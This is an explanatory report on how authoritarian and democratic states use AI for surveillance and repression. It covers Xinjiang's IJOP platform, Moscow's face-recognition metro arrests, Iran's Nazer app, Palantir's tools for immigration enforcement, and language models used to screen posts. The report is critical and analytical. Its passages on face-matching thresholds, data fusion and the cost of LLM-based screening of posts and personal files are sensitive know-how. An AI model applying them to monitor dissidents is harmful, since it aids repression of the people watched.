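# AI Surveillance by Authoritarian States, and How AI Licensing Could Be Turned to State Control

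## What surveillance, repression and licensing are

Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people in order to influence or control them. Repression means punishing or deterring political opposition by force, by law or by loss of opportunity, as when a critic of the government loses a job or a passport. Authoritarian states use surveillance to target repression. Police who know who organised a strike, for example, can arrest the organisers and leave everyone else at work. AI software can now do much of the watching, listening and reading that police forces used to need people to do.

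Rules meant to make AI safe can also aid repression. Some require developers to report to an authority or sellers to check who their customers are, and others let officials block a model. These rules give a government records on people and companies and powers over them, which that government or a later one could use against its opponents. Most of the concepts needed to judge this danger are older than AI and come from the study of dictatorship, taxation and banking.

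### The ruler's information problem

A ruler who punishes critics gives everybody a reason to flatter. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, illustrated this with the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he had done. Greek cities that held musical contests began sending Nero every prize for the lyre, and some of their envoys begged him to sing after dinner. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. He could not find out whether they admired his playing, and a dictator likewise cannot find out whether a crowd's devotion is real. The dilemma is that the more people fear the ruler, the less they say, and the less the ruler knows about what they might do.

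Silence also misleads a government's opponents. Kuran (1989) called it preference falsification when people who have come to dislike their government hide their wish for change because the opposition looks weak. Because they all hide it, the opposition continues to look weak. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can then bring down a government that seemed unshakeable. Kuran thought this was why the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 surprised the world.

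It does not follow that repression weakens a ruler on balance. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, start from the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu, who stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989 expecting applause, met jeers, and was dead within four days. They then build a small mathematical model of such a ruler's position. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither the ruler nor the opposition knows which. Both begin with the same probability *p* that the ruler is popular. Then the public gives a sign, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability *q*, which rises with the repressiveness of the regime, because frightened people cheer. Once the crowd has cheered, both sides should put the chance that the ruler is popular at

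*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

The opposition can challenge the ruler at a cost *k*, where holding power is worth 1. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not called out the security forces. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *k* is 0.4. In a mild regime where *q* is 0.2, cheers raise the probability that the ruler is popular to 0.68. A challenge would then succeed with a probability of at most 0.32, which is less than *k*, so the opposition does not challenge. Where *q* is 0.5, cheers raise the probability that the ruler is popular only to 0.46. A challenge would then succeed with probability 0.54 if the ruler does not call out the security forces, which makes it worth the risk.

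Mobilising is expensive, but less so for a state that already has a large security force on its payroll. The most repressive rulers in the model therefore always mobilise, even when nobody is rising against them. In a mild regime, both the ruler and the opposition believe the cheers, so a ruler who hears them does not need troops. The vulnerable ruler is the moderately repressive one who was not very likely to be popular to begin with. That ruler gambles that the cheers are sincere while the opposition gambles that they are not, and on this reading Ceauşescu lost such a gamble.

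The model treats popularity as a single fact about a whole population, and a ruler has other ways to manage uncertainty about it. Gehlbach and colleagues find that partly competitive elections help, because a victory that the opposition finds somewhat credible will deter a challenge. But a secret ballot doesn't identify the ruler's opponents, and the police have to know who they are to arrest, dismiss or frighten them individually.

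### Surveillance by human labour

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, got its names through a large staff and an even larger network of informers. The Stasi Records Archive counts roughly 91,000 full-time staff at the end of the 1980s. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported a count by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs of about 189,000 informers in 1989, up from an earlier estimate of 174,000. In a country of 16 million, there was one full-time employee for every 176 inhabitants and one informer for every 85, which DW rounds to one in 100. Staff and informers together made up about one person in 57.

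Somebody had to recruit each informer, meet them and read what they wrote. Informers also had to be willing, and Müller-Enbergs found that their main motive was political belief, which a government cannot simply command. Rulers who rely on people to carry out repression face a related problem, the punisher's dilemma, which Gehlbach and colleagues take from earlier work. The greater the threat to the regime, the more its agents will want in return for suppressing that threat.

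All this work did not solve the problem that Wintrobe and Kuran described, and the East German state fell even though the Stasi had files on a great many people. Lohmann (1994), cited by Gehlbach and colleagues, argued that the extent of discontent became common knowledge among East Germans only after people had protested in public.

### Registers and the reach of the state

Informers are a costly way to learn people's names, and states more often use registration. Registration is a duty to notify an authority of one's existence or activity, without needing its permission. It lets officials identify a place's people and property from documents without ever having visited, which the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility in *Seeing Like a State* (1998).

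Scott's clearest case is the Philippines under Spanish rule. Most Filipinos used baptismal names taken from a small number of saints, and tax collectors could not tell families apart. On 21 November 1849 the governor, Narciso Clavería, ordered them to take permanent Hispanic surnames from an official catalogue. Each town received a few pages of the alphabetical list, so in some regions the surnames in a whole town still begin with the same letter. Local officials were to keep a table of each person's name, age, marital status, occupation, tribute and labour owed, and exemptions. An extra column recorded changes, and their superiors would inspect it every month. Clavería expected the list to cost as much as 20,000 pesos and to bring in 100,000 or 200,000 a year. The decree listed an end to "unauthorized migrations" and to "hiding taxpayers" among the benefits.

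Clavería foresaw that people might ignore their new names, and told priests and officials to reject any petition, deed or application that did not use them. Even so, the scheme had serious flaws. Some local officials sent in incomplete returns or none, and because the new registers seldom noted people's old names, the state could no longer match people to its earlier tax and property records. An attempted census in 1872 was a fiasco. Still, by the twentieth century the great majority of Filipinos had the surnames Clavería had picked for them.

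Legibility contributes to what the sociologist Michael Mann called infrastructural power. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished this from despotic power, which is the range of things a ruling elite can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. The Red Queen who shouts "off with his head" has despotic power, but only over people who are within reach; once out of her sight, they are hard for her to catch. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. Mann's example is income tax. A modern state can assess and take it at source, without the consent of the taxpayer or the taxpayer's neighbours, which no state could do before about 1850. A state can have much or little of either kind of power, which gives four types:

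| | Little infrastructural power | Much infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Little despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **Much despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, Assyria | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Mann observed that infrastructural power has grown over the centuries, while despotic power has gone up and down. If that is right, later governments will inherit the registers and agencies that a democracy builds for good reasons, and a move from the bureaucratic type to the authoritarian one would need little new machinery. Mann offers some comfort, since he thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some infrastructural reach in exchange for despotic power, and mobilised their societies less fully in the Second World War than Britain did. But he also thought that infrastructural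 power makes despotic treatment of individuals and marginal groups more likely, including in democracies.

### Function creep

The reuse of such machinery is called function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) describes it as the expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes, and formally defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Many systems acquire new uses, and people call most of these innovation. Koops uses "creep" for a change in kind that nobody has properly acknowledged, so the debate it called for has not taken place.

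Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, was created to establish which member state had to deal with an asylum application. A 2013 regulation allowed police authorities and the EU police agency Europol to request comparisons with the stored prints, and a 2024 regulation gave the database what Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls "a multitude of purposes and functions". Legislators made both changes by published law, so the case fits poorly with Koops's formal definition, which describes function creep as imperceptible. This suggests that the plain description is more useful for government registers: function creep is the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the one that justified it, whether or not anybody hid the change.

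Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, goes further and objects to treating creep as an exception. Designers build data systems to be adaptable, so a system for controlling who enters a workplace can easily become one for tracking attendance. European data protection law requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it in ways incompatible with them, but police and intelligence agencies have broad mandates that let them override this principle in the name of security. Kornweitz argues from examples and doesn't count the systems that kept to their purpose, so the claim that creep is normal for every algorithmic system is too strong. One example does show that the mere possibility of a new use can frighten people. When the UN World Food Programme, which held biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with the American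 data firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data.

### Panopticons and chokepoints

Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Registration only requires a trader to notify the town hall before opening a shop, whereas licensing requires the trader to wait for its approval. The town hall can refuse, delay or revoke the licence, or attach conditions to it, as censors once did with printers.

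In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman distinguish between knowing about an activity and being able to stop it. They study international networks, many of which have a hub, a point through which most of the traffic passes because using it is cheaper than going round it. They argue that a state with authority over a hub can gain from it in two ways. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can observe many, is the information the state gains about the hub's users. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut them off.

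Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973 because telegraph and telex were slow and insecure, and because they did not want to depend on an American competitor's system. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for about 11,000 institutions. In 1992, an intergovernmental body against money laundering asked for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier like a telephone company, but its former chief Lenny Schrank later recalled that the request was when its managers began to think "that maybe we have some data that authorities would want".

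The bankers who wanted SWIFT as a faster alternative to telex did not have surveillance or sanctions in mind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury stopped asking SWIFT for its records and issued subpoenas, which were especially hard to resist because SWIFT kept a duplicate of the records in Virginia. For some years the Treasury searched them in secret for the movement of terrorist funds. In 2012 governments also used SWIFT to enforce sanctions. The European Union, under American pressure and with its own concerns about Iran's nuclear programme, banned messaging services from dealing with listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. The ban cut Iran's central bank off from the international payment system, and Iran made lifting it a priority in the nuclear negotiations.

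Authority over a hub did not automatically give a state both powers. Farrell and Newman stress that the state also needs suitable domestic laws and agencies, and for the internet the United States had only some of these. It could compel its technology companies to hand over data on foreigners, and did so on a large scale, but it had no comparable domestic means of cutting other countries off. Several administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests better.

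Licensing infrastructure is the set of registers, permits, identity checks, logs, reports and technical switches on which a licensing or oversight regime relies. Much of it consists of records: registers of developers, know-your-customer checks (a seller's duty to verify and write down who a customer is), usage logs (stored records of what a user asked a model and what it answered or did) and incident reports (notices to an authority that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm). A government looking for opponents can use these records to get names and the information linked to each name. Permits, and switches that block a model or a user, give a government leverage. Officials can put pressure on a company without knowing what its owners think of the government if the company needs their approval again next year.

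Surveillance and leverage overlap in practice, because anyone who applies for a licence has to give the state information on a form. But they differ in how they affect the ruler's ability to learn what people think. People leave many records while they are busy with something else, and a log of what someone typed in private is harder to fake than public cheering, at least until people learn who reads it. Leverage can leave the ruler knowing less, because it gives everyone who depends on a permit another reason to keep quiet.

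## How an AI surveillance system works, from camera to arrest

Before a camera recording can lead to an arrest, a surveillance system has to attach a name to the person recorded, link that name to other records and flag the person for police attention. Errors can occur at every step, and they usually carry through to later steps.

The best-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, which police use in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China with 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Since late 2016 the Chinese government has detained huge numbers of them, including, by credible estimates, up to a million in "political education" camps. Most of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to communicate with the IJOP, and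 had the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password, so they could see the app's forms, menus and source code but not the data or the central system. The report therefore has better evidence on what officers had to record and investigate than on how the central computers chose whom to investigate.

### Collection

The IJOP collects data from cameras, some of which have facial recognition or night vision, and from "wifi sniffers" that pick up the identifying addresses of phones and computers. It also draws on electricity meters, parcel deliveries and the entry systems of housing estates and schools. Since July 2016, drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, while equipment at the entrance reads their number plate. At some checkpoints where people show a card, a machine called a data door also logs the identifiers of their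 phones without notification.

People collect much of the rest. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit homes in Xinjiang regularly, and in late 2016 they began requiring officials to stay in those homes. The app prompts officials for a person's height, blood type, political affiliation, bank account and the colour of their car. For this information, the IJOP still depended on the kind of labour the Stasi relied on, but it gave the visitors a standard questionnaire and a single place to send the answers.

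Collection produces dated records, each placing a card, phone, vehicle or face at a location. The usual failure is a gap in the records, such as when a battery dies or a car spends a month at the mechanic's. When a phone, identity card or vehicle goes "off-grid", the IJOP app sends an officer to find out why. The app's list of possible reasons for a vehicle includes repair.

### Identification

A face has no number that a computer can look up exactly, as an identity card, number plate or phone does, so face recognition software has to compute numbers from a picture. It first finds the face, then rotates and scales it to a standard position. A neural network converts the result into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs labelled by person, adjusting it until pictures of the same person give similar vectors and pictures of different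 people give dissimilar ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How repressive regimes use facial recognition technology* (2024) found that gig workers around the world helped train some of the systems used in Russia.

The Moscow metro lets passengers pay with their faces. Guseyn Rimikhanov, one of its IT directors, told Popov (*Эксперт рассказал об уровне защищенности биометрической системы в метро Москвы*, 2026) that the system works with one "long, long vector" and that even the staff have no access to the photographs. Restricting access to the photographs does not stop the software from finding the same person again, because it needs only the vector.

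To compare two faces, the software measures how closely their vectors *u* and *v* point in the same direction. A common measure is

*s* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

which equals 1 when the directions are identical. A machine that checks whether a traveller matches the photo on an identity card makes one such comparison. A camera looking for wanted people compares each passing face with a whole gallery of stored vectors and reports a match if the best score exceeds a threshold. The output is a name with a score, and somebody has to decide what score is good enough. One screen of the IJOP app shows officers how closely a person's photograph matches the one on their identity card.

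A larger gallery produces more false matches. Suppose two different people score above the threshold once in a million comparisons, and the gallery holds 10,000 faces. If a metro with a million passengers a day compares each of them with the whole gallery, about one passenger in 100 will set off a false alarm, or 10,000 a day. Raising the threshold until different people match only once in 100 million comparisons cuts the false alarms to about 100 a day, but the software then misses more people who are in the gallery, especially in poor light or when the stored photograph is old.

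Lookalikes cause some of these errors. In April 2026, police in St Petersburg detained a man whom their system had identified as the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition System to Track Ukrainians Wanted for Arrest*, the officers checked his documents and found that he was Dmitry Galyaminsky, the singer of a Russian rock band, who resembles Gordon.

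A correct match can also lead to a pointless arrest if the person should never have been in the gallery. *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists*, from the press freedom group IPI, describes how police stopped a reporter named Ivanov as he entered the Moscow metro in 2022. The officers did not know why they were detaining him, only that the cameras had flagged him. His news outlet, SOTA, later worked out that the picture in the system came from a post SOTA had published about his release from an earlier detention. Police had detained him that time at an anti-war demonstration he was covering.

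### Data fusion

Data fusion links records from separate sources to one identified person. The records need a shared identifier, which in Xinjiang is the national identity card number. Human Rights Watch found that officials could search the IJOP by name, card number, address or the household's utility account, and could open a person's "full profile" if a superior approved. In a February 2018 report from Tekes County, a village party secretary showed the system to a superior. The secretary chose a household at random, and a technician immediately brought up its coordinates and information about the family.

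Linking records reveals things that no single record shows. A petrol station records who bought fuel, and the vehicle register lists who owns the car. Comparing the two shows who is driving someone else's car.

Fusion fails when the key points to the wrong person or one of the records is out of date. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said that an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. When her mother said 11 years, the police told her she was lying and that it was seven. Frightened, she accidentally cut off the call, then got a new SIM card with her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained both of them for buying the card and using it to call Aylin. Whichever figure was right, the police trusted the record over her mother's answer, and the new SIM card created another mismatch.

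Once the records are combined, other agencies use them for new purposes, a pattern known as function creep. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) cites government reports that openly describe officials using IJOP data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose model members of the Communist Party. In Turpan, officials used it to select politically reliable people for a scheme that sends Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion.

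It is unclear how far the data fusion extended. One menu in the app let an officer explain a missing person's absence by noting that they had left Xinjiang. Officers would not have needed to enter this if the IJOP had been connected to its counterparts in other provinces.

### Flagging

A flag turns a profile into a reason to act. Chinese authorities have described the IJOP as "predictive", and the state-owned contractor behind it, CETC, announced in 2016 that it would build a program to predict terrorism from unusual behaviour. Human Rights Watch found something cruder. Much of the system appeared to work through simple conditional rules of the form "if *a*, then *b*", although the researchers could not tell whether the central computers also ran more advanced software. The app contained rules like these:

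| Record | What sets off an inquiry | What the officer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol purchases and vehicle register | The buyer is not the car's registered owner | Why they differ, and whether this is suspicious |
| Electricity meter | "Unusual" consumption | Whether the person has new appliances, is renovating, farms, or owns tools with no reasonable domestic use |
| Phone tracking | The phone has gone "off-grid" | Why it disappeared |
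| Travel abroad | The person has been away "too long" | Where they went, why, and whom they know there |
| Residence registration and location | The person has moved into or out of a registered area | Their reasons, address and companions |

Other rules required officers to investigate the relatives of people who had obtained a new phone number, and anyone linked to a person abroad. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which hide a user's traffic from the local network. The authorities also regarded people as suspicious if they often avoided using the front door and did not socialise with their neighbours.

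The Aksu list shows that such flags could lead to detention. This leaked spreadsheet lists more than 2,000 people detained in Aksu prefecture between mid-2016 and late 2018, with a short reason for each detention. Human Rights Watch obtained it from Radio Free Asia and tested it in several ways. For example, Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 of the names as immediate family members.

One woman on the list, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, was there for "links to sensitive countries". The IJOP had flagged four calls from a foreign number in March 2017 and listed their lengths in seconds. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached Ms. T's sister. Other people were listed for reasons that included repeatedly switching off a phone, travelling to another city in Xinjiang, going on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, and being young. One man was listed because he had studied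 the Quran in the mid-1980s and later let his wife wear a veil.

Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about one in ten detentions, but did not allege that any of these people had committed, supported or plotted violence. They detained about four in five of them for being related to someone who had downloaded or shared banned material, or to someone already detained for terrorism or extremism.

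These flags failed in a different way from a false face match. The rule correctly detected the calls to Ms. T, but the calls were almost no evidence of whether she was dangerous. The Aksu list contains only people whom officials detained, so it cannot show how many others the IJOP flagged and officials then left alone.

### Police action

The IJOP sends a flag to an officer as an "investigative mission", with the person's details and a form to complete. The officer asks questions, often searches the person's phone, and notes whether the case needs further investigation. The app's source code lists three responses for people the system flags at a checkpoint: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. Police and other officials decided who went to the camps. Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or courts took part, although China's constitution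 requires one or the other to approve every arrest.

A flag in the system could restrict a person's movements even when police did not detain them. A man called Alim told Human Rights Watch that police had released him from a detention centre as innocent, and that he moved about freely for a week. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police took him to the station and advised him to stay out of public places. When he protested that he could go everywhere the week before, an officer told him, "They update the list every day."

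The last step depends on officials who may be tired, frightened or short of their arrest quotas. One who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that quotas had led officers to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and to accuse them of extremism. Later, the official said, officers rarely marked anyone as suspicious. They had more checks than they could do, so they asked leading questions ("you were working the fields?") and entered the answer that would close the case. Officers sent in false reports even though their superiors could monitor them through the app, which logged their locations and scored their performance. The IJOP stored these reports as data, so the government was getting unreliable information from its own police.

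All this evidence is from 2020 or earlier. By then there were signs that the IJOP was spreading. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC had built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for nearly US$43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority.

### Why most flagged people are innocent

Even a much more accurate system than the IJOP would flag mostly the wrong people if the people it sought were rare. Imagine a city of 10 million with 10,000 people who really do organise opposition. A system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

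- organisers flagged: 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000
- other people flagged: 0.01 × 9,990,000 = 99,900
- total flagged: 108,900

Only 9,000 of the 108,900 people flagged are organisers, or about 8%. The system misses another 1,000 organisers. For organisers to make up even half of the people flagged, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. This is because the base rate, the share of organisers in the population, is so low. Only one resident in 1,000 is an organiser, so a 1% false-flag rate among the other 999 wrongly flags about ten people for every organiser in the population.

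The list would still be useful to the police, because somebody on it is about 80 times as likely to be an organiser as a resident chosen at random. If questioning each person took one officer an hour, 55 officers, a tiny unit by the Stasi's standards, could get through the list in a year.

A court would ask for evidence against each person on the list, and an 8% chance of guilt would not justify detaining anyone. A government that answers to no court can decide for itself how much the errors matter. There are about 11 innocent people on the list for every organiser, so detaining everyone makes sense to a ruler who thinks that leaving one organiser free is more than 11 times as bad as detaining one innocent person. Official documents from Xinjiang contain the instruction that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", which suggests that the authorities gave very little weight to the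 harm done to innocent people. Officials with an arrest quota may even welcome false alarms, because each one helps them meet it.

Mass detention also harms the ruler. It angers families, removes people from work and overloads the officers who follow up the flags, as it did in Xinjiang. It also weakens the reason to obey, since people who expect to be detained whatever they do gain little by staying out of politics. But police may tolerate a lot of error before these problems matter to them. Even a list that is 8% right looks selective compared with the Moscow police sweep on the evening of 7 November 2026, when officers loaded some 150 to 200 people, most of them young, into vans in the Kitai-Gorod neighbourhood. Witnesses quoted in Meduza's *Moscow police call a weekend sweep of hundreds of young people* (2026) said that officers took "anyone and everyone". The police called it a preventive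 measure.

The example also assumes that "organiser" has a fixed meaning, so someone could in principle count the errors. In Xinjiang the authorities were looking for "untrustworthy" people, and they had no test for this that was independent of the system's results, so there was no way to show that the system was wrong about someone.

### Moscow: cameras that look for known critics

Moscow's police mostly start with a name or a photograph and use face recognition to find the person. The city had more than 3,000 cameras with live face recognition in September 2017. By September 2020 all of its roughly 175,000 cameras had it, and by 2022 the network had grown to more than 220,000 cameras, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

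In that case, the process took a week from protest to arrest. On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist holding a protest banner. The next day an anti-extremism unit of the metro police found pictures of the protest on Telegram, and by 26 August it had his name and address. On 30 August police went to his home, did not find him, and arrested him in the metro an hour later. Glukhin said the officers told him that the cameras had identified him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for not notifying the authorities of a solo demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure. The European court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, but by then the Russian government had not communicated with it about the case for over a year.

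Cameras allow police to let a demonstration proceed and detain participants later. The monitoring group OVD-Info counted 219 of these delayed detentions across Russia in 2018, most of them isolated cases. It recorded 121 in connection with the 2020 Khabarovsk protests, almost twice the number of detentions at the protests themselves. OVD-Info's *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters* describes how the practice reached Moscow in 2021.

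After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, police began detaining people before they could protest. Metro gates photograph each passenger, software compares the face with a database, and officers arrive within seconds or minutes. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* describes the case of Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee who had stood alone in Pushkin Square with a "Peace to Ukraine" sign. Police stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest in May 2022, released him, and detained him again on his way home. They also detained him in the metro in three later months.

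Reuters interviewed 29 people with similar experiences, and all but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them. One man was taking his wife and children to the theatre. The police charged none of the 29, but at least 12 signed a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement of a warning. The cameras had recognised these people correctly, so a more accurate algorithm would not have helped them.

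OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022, and Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* reports that 80 of them took place on two public holidays, 9 May and 12 June. By August 2023, OVD-Info (2023) knew of at least 595 uses of face recognition against dissenters. These figures are minimums because they include only cases the group learned of.

The gallery has since grown to include more kinds of people. Using leaked Kremlin documents, Carlson, Laine and colleagues (2024) reported that the authorities used face recognition to arrest people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In October 2025 a rights group described how a 19-year-old was detained in the metro while he was contesting his conscription. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) reported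 that enlistment offices flag the data of men who challenge their draft in court, so doing so can itself lead to arrest. In August 2026 police detained about 140 foreigners in the metro within a few hours, and Argumenty Nedeli's *Благодаря электронной системе распознавания лиц в московском метро за несколько часов задержали* (2026) credited face recognition. Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* reported that, according to the migration service, all of them were in the country unlawfully and on a register.

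The government defends the cameras as a tool against crime. Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said in August 2026 that face recognition had identified more than 30,000 criminals (Vesti.ru, *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*). Even if that is true, the police can use the same cameras to search for a thief or a man with a poster, depending only on whose photograph they add to the system. The system is also likely to gain more sources of data. *Russia plans wider use of biometrics across public life* (Gerden, 2026) describes plans to extend biometrics across transport, shops and public services.

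### Iran: number plates and informers

Iran requires women to cover their hair, and its police use a phone app called Nazer to enforce the rule in vehicles. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran described the app in March 2025. Police officers and approved members of the public enter a vehicle's number plate and where and when they saw a woman in it with her hair uncovered. The system then texts the registered owner a warning that the police may impound the vehicle. An update in September 2024 extended the app to women in taxis, ambulances and public transport.

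Nazer takes less work than the Stasi's methods did, because an informer only fills in a short form and the police only search the vehicle register. But a number plate identifies the car's owner rather than the woman inside it, so a taxi driver can face a penalty for a passenger's uncovered hair. This weakness may suit the authorities, because it gives drivers a reason to enforce the rule themselves.

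The mission also reported the use of drones to look for women without headscarves in Tehran and southern Iran, and face recognition software at the entrance of Amirkabir University in Tehran. Iran had suspended a harsher headscarf law in December 2024, but the mission found that the state increasingly relied on technology to enforce the existing rules.

### Palantir and immigration enforcement in the United States

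Democratic governments also routinely use data fusion. For more than a decade, the American company Palantir has supplied case-management software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people from the interior of the United States. In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help select people for arrest, track those who leave the country voluntarily, and speed up deportations.

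In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows officers possible targets for deportation as points on a map. Officers can open a file on each person, which includes a score for how likely the person is to live at the address shown. The score does not indicate whether the government may lawfully deport them. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department, which collected them for other purposes. The tax authority has also passed data to immigration officers. If an address is out of date, officers may go to a stranger's home. They may also go to a neighbourhood because the map shows many points close together, and there they will also meet people who are not on the map.

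Palantir says that it supplies software and its customers control their own data, and it denies building a master database of Americans. That addresses the fear of a company that watches everybody, but not the concern about what an agency can do once its records are linked. American courts give people ways to challenge such a system that Uyghurs in Xinjiang never had. For example, part of what the public knows about ELITE comes from an ICE officer who had to answer questions about it under oath, whereas Human Rights Watch had to reverse-engineer a copy of a police app to learn what the IJOP flagged.

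## Language models used to monitor and censor speech

The IJOP and the Moscow cameras relied mostly on data about people's movements, purchases, phones and faces. To learn what people think from what they write, a government also needs somebody to read it. Keyword filters made this easier, but they miss writing that only hints at a banned subject and flag official notices that contain a banned word.

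A large language model is software that learns from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Given a whole post and an instruction in ordinary words, it can return a judgement such as "mocks the leadership". It can handle much slang and irony, works in many languages, and can summarise everything a person has posted. Officials who want to look for something new only have to rewrite the instruction.

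Fast censorship doesn't always require a language model. In September 2025, a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat who joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on his computer but disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague. When another user tried the same phrase, it also vanished. A simple keyword filter would produce the same result.

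Software still struggles with speech designed to evade it. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, studied 100 job advertisements that Chinese companies posted in 2025 for content reviewers. The companies still wanted people with "political acumen" to judge satire, coded speech and stories that might soon become sensitive. Law attributes part of the difficulty to an "authoritarian data problem": people who fear punishment write less openly, so the software has fewer examples of dissent to learn from. This is a version of the dictator's dilemma, with software in place of the ruler. The argument applies best to older programs that learned from labelled examples, because a current language model can sometimes interpret a new pun from its context. But a person still has to identify new political symbols for the model, such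 as the blank sheets of paper that protesters in China held up against Covid restrictions.

### The cost of reading a million posts a day

Suppose a police department wants to sort one million posts a day. The reviewers' pay below comes from the advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected, and every other figure is an assumption:

- A post is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the instructions that go with each post take another 400.
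- The model answers in 20 tokens, enough for a category and a score.
- A cheap model costs $0.20 per million tokens read and $1 per million tokens written.
- A person needs ten seconds per post and works eight hours a day, 22 days a month.
- A reviewer earns ¥3,000 to ¥6,000 a month, or about $420 to $840.

The model costs $100 a day for 500 million input tokens and $20 a day for 20 million output tokens, or $3,600 over a 30-day month. A person can read 2,880 posts a day, or about 63,000 a month, so reading all 30 million would take 474 people. Their wages would total between $200,000 and $400,000 a month, 55 to 110 times the model's cost. A model at 25 times the price would cost $90,000, still less than half the lowest wage estimate. These figures exclude the costs of engineers, managers, offices and collecting the posts.

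If people check the posts a model flags, they soon become the main expense. If the model flags 1% of posts and each takes a minute to review, the work requires 29 reviewers, who cost $12,000 to $24,000 a month, several times as much as the model. Law notes that it is unclear whether AI has cut China's overall spending on "stability maintenance", and the cost of reviewers may be one reason.

The saving matters more for files on individuals. The model can read a person's 5,000 posts, about 500,000 tokens, for ten cents, while a human reader would need 14 hours. A police force that relies on human readers has to choose whom to read about, and will probably start with people it already suspects. At ten cents per person, it can order a summary on everyone who signed a petition, although it will flag more innocent people as the number of files grows.

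### Systems in use in China

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, which has created a market for censorship software. Ryan and colleagues describe how Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, three of the country's largest technology companies, built these systems for their own use and now sell them to smaller firms. In Baidu's system, models screen uploads and, depending on a probability score, block them, slow their spread or queue them. Human reviewers handle borderline cases, and their decisions become training data for the models.

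These systems also keep records on the people who post. Tencent's system assigns users risk scores, penalizes repeat violations more heavily, and can cover group chats and nicknames in workplace software. Baidu has reported cooperating with the police in more than 100 criminal cases. Its tools for this focus on fraud and cybercrime, but a platform could refer political cases to the police in the same way. Much of this information comes from the companies' own descriptions, which are good evidence that the products exist but weaker evidence that they work as well as claimed.

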